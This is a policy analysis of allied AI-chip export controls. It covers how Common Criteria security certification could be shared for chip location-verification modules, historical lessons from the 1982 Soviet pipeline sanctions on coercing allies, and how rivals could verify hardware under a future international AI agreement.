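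A chip group would find it harder to rebut the charge that it is a cartel. Its members' companies hold near-monopolies, and the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act listed American competitiveness as a reason to apply the same rules to foreign chips. The group could publish how many sales its members refused and why, and let buyers' governments comment on rule changes before they took effect. The NSG keeps its discussions confidential, which helps its members agree but makes it hard for outsiders to test the same accusation.

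## Mutual recognition of security evaluations

A supplier group that demands location verification has to know whether a designer's version of it works, so someone must attack the chip and try to steal its key. If each of the five chip-producing states ran its own tests, Nvidia would have to show its circuit designs and source code to five sets of examiners for every new model. Under mutual recognition, each state would accept the others' test certificates, which would reduce the number of evaluations from 20 a year to four if four designers each released one model a year.

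Governments already recognize each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls and smart cards, using an international standard called the Common Criteria. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States developed it to replace their separate national criteria, according to SCCS, Singapore's certification scheme.

### From product to certificate

An evaluation has five steps:

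1. The developer defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, or part of one, that the laboratory will test. For an accelerator, this could be just the security module that holds the key.
2. The developer normally picks a protection profile, a public document listing the threats that any product of that type must resist and the functions it needs.
3. The developer writes a security target, which explains how this particular product meets those requirements.
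4. An independent laboratory studies the design, tests the functions and attacks the product.
5. A certifier, which is either a government body or a private company, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

Two scales describe how demanding the evaluation was. Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and reflect how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and its design. A separate scale from 1 to 5 reflects the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge of the attacker the laboratory imitated. Neither scale measures how many security functions a product has, so a chip with one function can earn a higher level than a firewall with many.

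### Where recognition stops

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement has 36 members. Half of them issue certificates and the rest only accept them, according to the membership list on the Common Criteria website.

Members of the arrangement normally recognize certificates only up to EAL2. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they recognize certificates up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical group writes with the arrangement's approval. They treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2.

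This limit on recognition is serious for chip security. EAL2 requires the laboratory to imitate an attacker at level 2 of 5, and EAL4 an attacker at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are meant for situations like that of a smuggler who owns an accelerator and can take it apart at leisure. If a Dutch laboratory spent months attacking a security module with lasers and the module earned EAL5, American officials would only have to treat it as EAL2 under the arrangement.

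| State | Status in the arrangement | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues certificates | NIAP, which the National Security Agency runs |
| Netherlands | Issues certificates | Private certifiers under government supervision |
| Japan | Issues certificates | IPA, a government agency |
| South Korea | Issues certificates | The IT Security Certification Center |
| Taiwan | Not a member | No certifier that the arrangement recognizes |

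Taiwan applied to join but could not because of its diplomatic situation, according to a report for Taiwan's communications regulator on the standard's 2018 conference (劉 and 徐, 2019, *出席 2018 年第 17 屆國際共同準則研討會（ICCC 2018）*). This matters less than Taiwan's absence from Wassenaar, because a company from anywhere can have a product certified in a member state. According to a press release in DIGITIMES, a testing company with a laboratory in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, has helped 12 chip companies in the Asia-Pacific region get German certification covering more than 20 factories. Taiwan could also accept foreign certificates under its own law, but other states would have no duty to accept Taiwanese ones.

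Malaysia and Singapore both issue certificates under the arrangement. They could therefore test location features themselves, which might make an allied requirement easier for them to accept.

Members' experience with evaluating chips varies widely. 劉 and 徐 report that in 2018 smart-card chips accounted for 39 of the 64 products with valid Dutch certificates, while 76 percent of Japan's certified products were copiers. A Dutch certificate for a security module would therefore probably carry more weight than a Japanese one, at least at first. The Netherlands could play a more useful role in chip security by testing products than by adopting its own location rule.

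### The EU's own scheme

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which uses the same standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created two grades, "substantial" for attacker levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 to 5. Companies may not assess their own products at either grade. Laboratories and certifiers need accreditation for "substantial" and a further government authorization for "high".

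Certifiers have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. According to FMV, a Swedish defence agency that certifies products, national certifiers in the EU could not issue new certificates under the old schemes after February 27, 2026, and private certifiers were to take over the work. The Dutch government has authorized one of these, TrustCB, for both grades.

The change conflicted with the older arrangement, whose members expect a government to issue each certificate or supervise the work. Under a 2025 compromise, a private certifier's EUCC certificate can also carry the arrangement's mark if a government body oversees that evaluation. *EUCC*, a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls this a short-term solution and says that full mutual recognition doesn't exist yet. The compromise also keeps the old ceiling, so a "high" certificate can still count as only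 EAL2 in the United States.

The EU could recognize American, Japanese or South Korean certificates at the "high" grade by signing an agreement with each country. The other country would need an independent public authority with powers to investigate and penalize, and the two sides would have to review each other's certifiers. These conditions seem reasonable, but the rules could change before anyone meets them, because in January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law on certification and supply-chain security (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

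### Smart cards and tachographs

The EU scheme normally allows tests at attacker levels 4 and 5 only for products with established test methods. Most of these products are either smart cards and similar chips or devices with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

Smart cards are the nearest precedent for a tamper-resistant accelerator. A bank card holds a secret key, which a thief can try to extract. To test the chip's resistance, laboratories measure its power use while it signs a message, disturb it with voltage spikes or laser pulses, and put tiny probes on its wiring. European states accepted each other's smart-card certificates at the higher assurance levels for years under an agreement called SOG-IS. The EUCC builds on that agreement. SOG-IS members trusted each other's laboratories because they had worked out the attack methods together.

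An accelerator is far larger and more complex than a smart card, but the laboratory would not have to attack all of it. The European Commission's December 2025 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), recommends a protection profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. The rules also allow composite evaluation, in which one laboratory tests an underlying component and another reuses the results when testing the product built on it. Nvidia could therefore have one security module certified and put it in several generations of accelerators.

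The amendment also lists profiles for tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, including one for an external satellite-positioning unit. A haulage company that wants to hide a journey has the device in its possession and a motive to tamper with it, much like a smuggler with an accelerator chip. Certifiers therefore already have some experience with location equipment whose owner may be the attacker.

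Factories need checking too, because an employee who copied keys during production would defeat the chip's protections. Dutch, French, German and Spanish certifiers informally accepted each other's factory audits for more than a decade, according to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*. The December amendment lists a document on reusing such audits. A similar understanding among the five states would spare TSMC a separate visit from each government.

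### A protection profile for location verification

A profile for location verification could cover the accelerator's security module, its firmware and the code that answers pings. It would exclude the landmark servers and the network. It would assume that the attacker owns the chip, can keep it in a laboratory for months and controls its connection.

| Threat | Required function | What the laboratory would try |
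|---|---|---|
| The owner copies the key into a device near the landmark server | The key stays inside a protected module | Measure power use and electromagnetic signals, disturb the chip, probe its wiring |
| The owner reuses an old reply or prepares one in advance | The chip signs a new random number from the server, together with its serial number and firmware version | Replay old replies, alter messages, obtain a signature before the server's message arrives |
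| The owner installs altered firmware | The chip starts only with firmware the designer has signed, and refuses outdated versions | Load unsigned, damaged and old firmware, disturb the chip during the check |
| Someone sends other commands through the ping channel | The channel accepts only pings and returns only signed replies | Send malformed and unknown commands, search the source code for hidden ones |
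| Heavy work slows the reply and makes the chip look farther away | The chip signs within one millisecond, even at full load | Time thousands of replies under different loads |

The last requirement would limit the error from signing to 100 kilometres. The fourth would partly address the allies' worry about remote shutdown, because a Dutch laboratory could confirm that the tested ping channel has no shutdown command. The laboratory would have to examine the rest of the firmware to rule one out elsewhere.

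The profile would also have to specify an attacker level. Level 5, the strictest, may be more than location verification needs. A skilled team that needed a week to extract each chip's key would take about five and a half years to hide the 288 chips in four racks. A firmware flaw is more dangerous because a smuggler could exploit it on every chip at once. A collaborative profile at EAL4 with very strict firmware tests might therefore be enough, and the existing arrangement would recognize it. The risk is that a team could get much faster after extracting its first key.

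A collaborative profile already exists for "dedicated security components", the general type of module that would hold the key. A location profile could build on it by adding requirements for the timing and content of the reply.

### What the certificate would leave open

The certificate would show that one version of the module had the required functions and resisted attacks of a stated strength. It would not show where any chip was. It also would not show that the landmark servers' reports were truthful, because the servers would be outside the target of evaluation. The states could have the servers evaluated separately, but an operator could still falsify reports afterwards.

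Firmware is a harder problem because it changes after testing. The European Commission requires each product sold as certified to be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. Small changes need only a short report, but the December amendment counts a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires a new evaluation. If Nvidia fixed a serious flaw, it would have to either release uncertified firmware or leave customers with vulnerable chips until the new evaluation was finished.

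The EU scheme partly solves this problem, since a laboratory can assess the developer's procedure for issuing patches as part of the original evaluation. Including the firmware version in each signed reply would also help. The landmark server could then compare it with a list of certified versions and allow, for example, 90 days to review an urgent fix.

Laboratories also miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed how to extract secret keys from widely used Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic signals. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. The attack requires physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have. The states should therefore treat their confidence in certified chips as provisional, and agree in advance on what to do about chips that have already shipped if a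 flaw is found.

### Slow tests and fast chips

The most common complaint about the Common Criteria is that evaluations take too long. Japanese evaluations completed in 2017 took 12 months on average, and the slowest took 23, according to 劉 and 徐. Nvidia now releases new chips roughly every year, so an accelerator could be close to replacement by the time it was certified. Britain, one of the standard's founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records Britain's explanation that product evaluations were becoming less relevant to security as a whole and that few developers or customers wanted them.

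Writing the profile could take even longer. The technical group for dedicated security components released its first list of threats for comment in December 2016 and published the finished profile in September 2020. If work on a location profile began in January 2027 and took as long, and the first evaluation then took a year, no chip would be certified until the second half of 2031. The schedule in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would have Commerce issue its final rule almost four years earlier.

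But some of those years can be avoided. A company can have a product certified against its own security target without waiting for a profile, although recognition would then stop at EAL2. Experience also shortens the process. According to 劉 and 徐, developers who knew the process and had their documents ready could get a Dutch certificate at attacker level 5 in three to five months. That is encouraging for smart-card makers, but Nvidia's first evaluation would probably take longer.

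Lighter tests are another option. In 2018 the Dutch government offered one that took at most eight weeks and cost no more than €45,000, and Malaysia had one that took a month or two. The Malaysian result counts only in Malaysia, so relying on such tests would again lead to repeated reviews unless the states agreed to recognize each other's results. France and Germany have recognized each other's lighter certificates since 2022.

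The five states could start with a short test of the firmware and the signed reply, and require the full hardware evaluation for later generations of chips. Nvidia could easily afford either, but small designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI would find the cost harder to bear. A government that wanted them to comply might have to subsidize their first evaluation, as Malaysia has done for local developers.

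### Who pays the laboratory

The developer normally chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. The problem may be worse for location verification than for bank cards. Banks lose money when criminals copy cards, so they want demanding tests. Nvidia gets paid for a chip whether or not it is later smuggled, and few of its customers would ask for a location check that is hard to defeat.

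A certifier is supposed to catch a laboratory's careless work, but the two may belong to the same company. The testing company atsec reports in *One Year of EUCC* that it now has a certification arm, which has approved two atsec laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and will work with both. Under EU rules, independent bodies accredit the laboratories, governments authorize those that do "high" evaluations, and outside experts review each "high" certifier at least every five years. These checks deserve some trust, but they are not yet uniform even within the EU. European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* says that two years into the scheme, national accreditation bodies still had to agree on how to accredit laboratories.

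A better safeguard would be for the five governments to pay for occasional second tests. They could buy certified accelerators on the open market and give them to a laboratory in another state, with a bonus for the laboratory if it extracts a key. The first laboratory would then know that a competitor might embarrass it. Buying the chips anonymously would also show whether the designer was selling the same product it submitted for testing.

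### When a state declines a certificate

Under SOG-IS (1999), a state did not have to recognize a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, and the Common Criteria arrangement has a similar exception. The Dutch government, for instance, has used separate national evaluations for such products. The Dutch defence ministry could therefore reject an American certificate, even a sound one, for accelerators that process military secrets.

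This exception covers only the sensitive use, so it should not affect an ordinary commercial data centre. More broadly, a state can recognize a test without having to accept the product. The laboratory atsec completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and 52 of the products appeared on NIAP's list of approved products. Some of the others were probably missing because their developers never sought a listing. Even so, a recognized European certificate alone does not seem to qualify a product for sale to the American government. BIS could likewise recognize a Dutch test of a chip's key and still reject the chip on other grounds.

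An ally that fears hidden access may also distrust an American certificate, because the National Security Agency runs the American scheme. It might also worry that the agency would learn about weaknesses before anyone fixed them. Nvidia could address these concerns by using a Dutch or Japanese laboratory, but American officials would then have to accept that a foreign laboratory had seen the design of the country's most valuable chips. The EU rules require the laboratory to protect trade secrets, and Nvidia could insist that examiners read the source code only on Nvidia's premises.

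The five states could address most of these points in a separate agreement covering only location-verification modules. It could recognize tests up to level 5 and let a state that doubted a certificate order a second test at its own expense. A state that still rejected the certificate would have to give the other governments its technical reasons in confidence. The agreement could name certification authorities as its participants, which would let Taiwan join without the others having to recognize it as a state.

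## Coerced and negotiated harmonization, and the legitimacy of later verification

Two governments can adopt the same chip rule for different reasons. One may have agreed to it in exchange for something it wanted, while the other gave in after the United States threatened its largest company. Their laws might have the same wording but not work equally well. Why each government adopted the rule could also matter later, if governments want evidence from AI chips to check compliance with an international AI agreement.

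### Threats, offers and the cases between

One government coerces another when it threatens to make the other worse off than it is now unless the other adopts a rule. In a negotiation, a government that refuses loses only what the other side was offering. Many cases are mixed, because the two sides bargain over terms while one of them can impose a fallback. The MATCH Act is a mixed case close to the coercive end, because it sets a deadline and provides for American controls for allies that miss it.

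Whether a proposal is coercion or an offer depends on what the other state's companies can already do. Dutch companies can already buy accelerators for use at home without an American licence, so threatening to end that would be coercion. Giving Dutch cloud companies the exemption that American ones have in Malaysia would be an offer. Malaysia's position is less clear. Its companies have needed licences since November 2026, so waiving the licence for chips that respond to pings now looks like an offer. In October, before the requirement began, proposing it together with the waiver would have looked like a threat.

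### Obedience and legitimacy

According to Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, a state might obey a rule because it fears punishment, because it benefits from the rule, or because it believes it ought to obey. Only the last of these is legitimacy, which here means accepting that the rule-maker has the right to decide. A government can accept that right and still dislike a particular rule, or obey for years without accepting the right.

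In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish the belief that an institution has the right to rule from whether it actually has that right. The belief helps predict whether states will cooperate. They expect support that rests on moral reasons to last longer than support that rests on self-interest or threats, because interests change and threats lose credibility.

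A rule-maker can gain this acceptance in several ways:

- Consent: the state agreed to the rule. Buchanan and Keohane think this is not enough to make an institution legitimate, partly because many governments are undemocratic.
- Reciprocity: the rule also binds its maker. The Chip Security Act does poorly here, since it apparently would not cover chips that stay in the United States.
- Fair procedure: those affected had a hearing and can challenge a decision.
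- Good results: the rule finds smuggled chips without accusing many honest owners.

Hurd expects a system built on coercion to spend heavily on surveillance and get little compliance when unobserved. This would seriously weaken a location rule, because the rule relies on local officials to look for chips that stop reporting. A government that resented the rule could pass exactly the law Washington wanted and then wait a month before sending officials to investigate.

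### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

The best-documented test of coercion among these allies arose over a 3,000-mile pipeline that the Soviet Union planned for carrying gas from Siberia to western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply the compressors, and West Germany, France and Italy would be the main buyers of the gas. According to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), the Reagan administration feared that the allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil and needed orders for their factories.

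#### What Reagan ordered

On December 29, 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan stopped licensing American oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. The allies had about five hours' warning, according to Nephew's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019). General Electric could no longer ship $175 million worth of rotors and other parts for the European compressors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under a General Electric licence.

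For several months the administration bargained with the threat of a wider ban, with some success. The European Community cut some imports from the Soviet Union, and Western governments raised the minimum interest rate on Soviet export credit. State Department officials also reached an understanding with France that it would push for tighter credit if the United States helped support the franc. Reagan did not honour it, and President Mitterrand announced that France would do no more.

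On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. It applied even to contracts already under way. Cogswell (1984), in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, notes that a company obeying the ban would have to pay the Soviet Union damages for failing to deliver.

#### How the allies defied it

European companies began to comply. Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work on its compressors. But on July 22 France ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and in August it used a 1959 requisition law to make Dresser France fulfil its order. Britain invoked a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade and gave similar orders to four companies. Italy and West Germany also stood by their contracts.

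The case report *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992) concerns whether an American president could enforce the embargo against a foreign company on the grounds that Americans owned it. In September 1982 the court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver the goods.

The European objection was legal as well as commercial. The European Communities' formal protest that August, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982), argued that a state may regulate its own territory and its own nationals, and that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also pointed out that American law forbade American companies to join certain foreign boycotts. The Communities could dismiss national security as a justification because Reagan had relied on his foreign policy powers. That part of the argument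 would be weaker against a rule under the Chip Security Act, whose declared purpose is national security.

The allies also complained that the United States was protecting its own trade. Reagan refused to stop American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Nephew says Japan's prime minister agreed in 1981 to hold back a Komatsu sale of pipe-laying machines, and ten days later the United States licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to make the same export. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, made a similar complaint in November 2026 about American chip sales to China. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

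#### How it ended

After a ship left Le Havre with three compressors in late August, the United States barred Dresser France and the French manufacturer Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within about two weeks it was limiting such penalties to oil and gas equipment, and it then imposed these narrower penalties on Italian, British and West German companies as each of them shipped. The penalties also hurt American suppliers, and in September the House of Representatives passed a bill to lift the sanctions, but with a condition on Soviet forced labour that would have been hard to meet.

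By November the administration was looking for a way to end the sanctions. The National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982) records George Shultz, the secretary of state, saying that the Soviets would eventually finish the pipeline and that keeping the sanctions until then would look like failure. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the allies would not have moved without the pain of the sanctions, but he called most of the resulting paper "basically an agreement to consider an agreement".

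Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13. The text of his address at the Reagan Library (1982) lists what the allies had agreed to do:

- sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives
- strengthen controls on strategic goods
- monitor their financial dealings with the Soviet Union and harmonize their export credit

In a second Reagan Library transcript (1982), a reporter told Reagan that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing". The British and French foreign ministers described the lifting of the sanctions as a unilateral American decision. European companies signed another $1.5 billion of contracts with the Soviets in the next six months.

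The studies still led the allies to agree, by July 1983, to avoid undue dependence on any one gas supplier and to encourage talks on buying Norwegian gas, according to the CIA's *Public Information Strategy for Highlighting Results of East-West Economic Work Program* (1983). That document was a plan for publicizing the results, so it presents them favorably, but it states that most of the conclusions were not legally binding. Charles Ries, who worked on energy at the State Department, says in an oral history excerpted by Masoud that European companies later paid extra to develop Norwegian fields, which left Europe less dependent on Soviet gas than it would have been.

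Both sides can therefore cite this case. The order failed, since the companies shipped their equipment and the Soviet Union built the pipeline. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (August 1982) even judged that the sanctions had made finishing it a matter of Soviet prestige. Pressure probably did make energy security a higher priority for the allies. But the concessions on credit came before Reagan carried out his threat, and the work on gas mostly came after he lifted the sanctions.

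### Speed, completeness and durability

The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines mixed negotiation with American pressure. COCOM was mostly negotiated, though there was also a threat to cut off aid.

| | 1982 pipeline order | 2023 understanding | COCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Some companies obeyed within weeks, until their governments overruled them | Allied rules took effect six to seven months later | Began work about two months after the governments agreed |
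| Completeness | Low: French, Italian, British and West German companies all shipped | Partial: narrower than the American rules | Fairly high, with exceptions and some cheating |
| Durability | Under five months | Still in force, and wider since 2024 | 44 years |

In these cases the negotiated arrangements did better, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the United States tends to coerce when talks have already failed, and those cases are harder. Coercion has also worked. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within four months of the May 2020 rule, and Taiwan's government did not order it to continue. The reaction of the company's own government seems to matter a great deal.

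European governments may be less willing to resist now than in 1982. In 2019, Nephew saw less political will for a confrontation and said companies generally deferred to Washington, although he called this cooperation "relatively brittle". The Dutch response to the MATCH Act will test that willingness. According to Ma, Sjoerdsma said that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

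Coercion can also drive customers away. Cogswell quotes a House committee's estimate that the pipeline controls cost American companies more than $850 million in exports. Nephew reports that American companies later had more trouble selling to Europeans who feared another embargo. A South Korean chip designer could use the same fear to sell its accelerators.

### Does coercion now spoil verification later?

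The worry about a future AI agreement can be put as an argument:

1. An international AI agreement would need rival states, including China, to trust evidence from chips.
2. If the United States forced its allies to adopt chip security rules, the system would look like an instrument of American power.
3. China would not trust evidence from such a system.
4. Coercion now would therefore make verification harder later.

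The first premise is mostly right. Inspectors, satellite images and records of electricity use could do some of the verification, but neither they nor a location ping can show what a chip is computing. An agreement that limited the training of large models would need evidence about workloads, which the Chip Security Act does not require. It would also have to cover Huawei's chips, on which no American rule requires security mechanisms. Much of the later verification system would therefore be new, whatever happens to the present one.

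The second premise is true, but it is unclear whether coercion makes much difference to it. Chinese critics do cite coercion. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that Washington was trying "to dictate how sovereign nations regulate business activities". But China's regulator summoned Nvidia over tracking in July 2025, when no law required tracking and no ally was under pressure to adopt one. A rule that five allies wrote freely together would still target chips smuggled into China.

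The third premise is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1972, yet they signed agreements limiting nuclear missiles. Each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A rival can rely on evidence that it collects itself or can test, even if it deeply distrusts the other government.

Coercing allies would probably do limited direct harm to an agreement with China, but the indirect harm could be larger. Beijing might accept a Dutch laboratory or a Japanese server operator as a go-between more readily than an American one, but only if it believed that the Dutch or Japanese government could refuse a request from Washington. If Washington had forced the security rule on those governments, Beijing would have good evidence that they could not refuse.

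### The case for building first

Defenders of pressure can reply that governments cannot agree to share a system that doesn't exist. Nobody knows how often a million chips would fail their checks, or how many of those failures an inspector could explain. A working system would produce those numbers and leave negotiators with less to argue about. If allies would otherwise spend years discussing the system, pressure might be the only way to get it working in time.

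The need for a working system is a weak reason to coerce allies, because the United States could learn most of what it needs to know by pinging chips in American data centres, which requires no foreign consent. Doing so would also answer the complaint about reciprocity. Pressure is more useful for getting allied designers to add the feature and allied officials to follow up on chips that do not respond, though reluctant obedience works worst for follow-up.

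Defenders can also say that acceptance may come later. Hurd gives this some support, since he expects coercive orders either to collapse or to become less coercive as people come to accept certain practices. Taiwan reportedly agreed in a trade deal to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law, years after TSMC first obeyed it. This may be growing acceptance, or just another concession in exchange for access to the American market. Either way, it isn't evidence about China, which would get no vote on the allies' rule and no benefit from it.

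### Who would have to control the hardware

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare the data centres where they kept their accelerators. Nvidia puts a secret key into each of its chips. If American officials made the company copy one chip's key into a second device, that device could sit at a declared site in Ohio and answer location pings while the chip trained a secret model elsewhere. China could not detect this from the replies. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

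The country under inspection therefore cannot have sole control of the keys and the measuring device. The inspecting country cannot have sole control either, because it could hide a function that copies the inspected country's models or shuts down its chips. Each side needs a way to check hardware that the other side has handled.

Research on AI verification offers two partial answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a monitoring processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, with an open-source design that any government could examine. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several largely independent layers of verification, including features inside the chip, separate devices attached to it, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer were compromised, the others might still catch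 a violation. They note that engineers had not yet built or stress-tested some of these technologies.

A separate device looks more promising for rivals than a feature inside an American accelerator. It can be much simpler, and the two countries could build it together. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, but random selection would help. Suppose China receives 20 devices to monitor an American data centre, and the United States has secretly altered four. China picks ten at random to take apart and installs the other ten. The chance that all four altered devices escape is:

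(16 choose 10) ÷ (20 choose 10) = 8,008 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 4 percent

This works only if engineers can recognize an alteration when they open the device, which is another reason to keep the device simple. It also requires the United States and China to let equipment approved by the other into their most valuable data centres, which may be harder to achieve than the engineering.

### Acceptance by allies and by China

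Negotiation could win the allies' acceptance without doing much to win China's. COCOM satisfied its members for decades, but the Soviet Union, its main target, had no reason to regard it as legitimate. The Dutch server operator or the shared testing agreement would meet many Dutch concerns, but neither would give China a say.

China accepts some export-control groups. It has a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and SIPRI notes that a Chinese white paper of late 2025 stressed its active role there. But allied chip controls would still target China even if the allies negotiated them without coercion.

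China would probably accept chip-based verification only if the rules applied equally to American and Chinese data centres and China helped design the equipment. It would also want assurance that the data would not help BIS find new companies to put on the Entity List. The United States would find it difficult to promise this if the same servers were also used to detect smuggled chips, so it would do better to keep verification and smuggling detection separate from the start.
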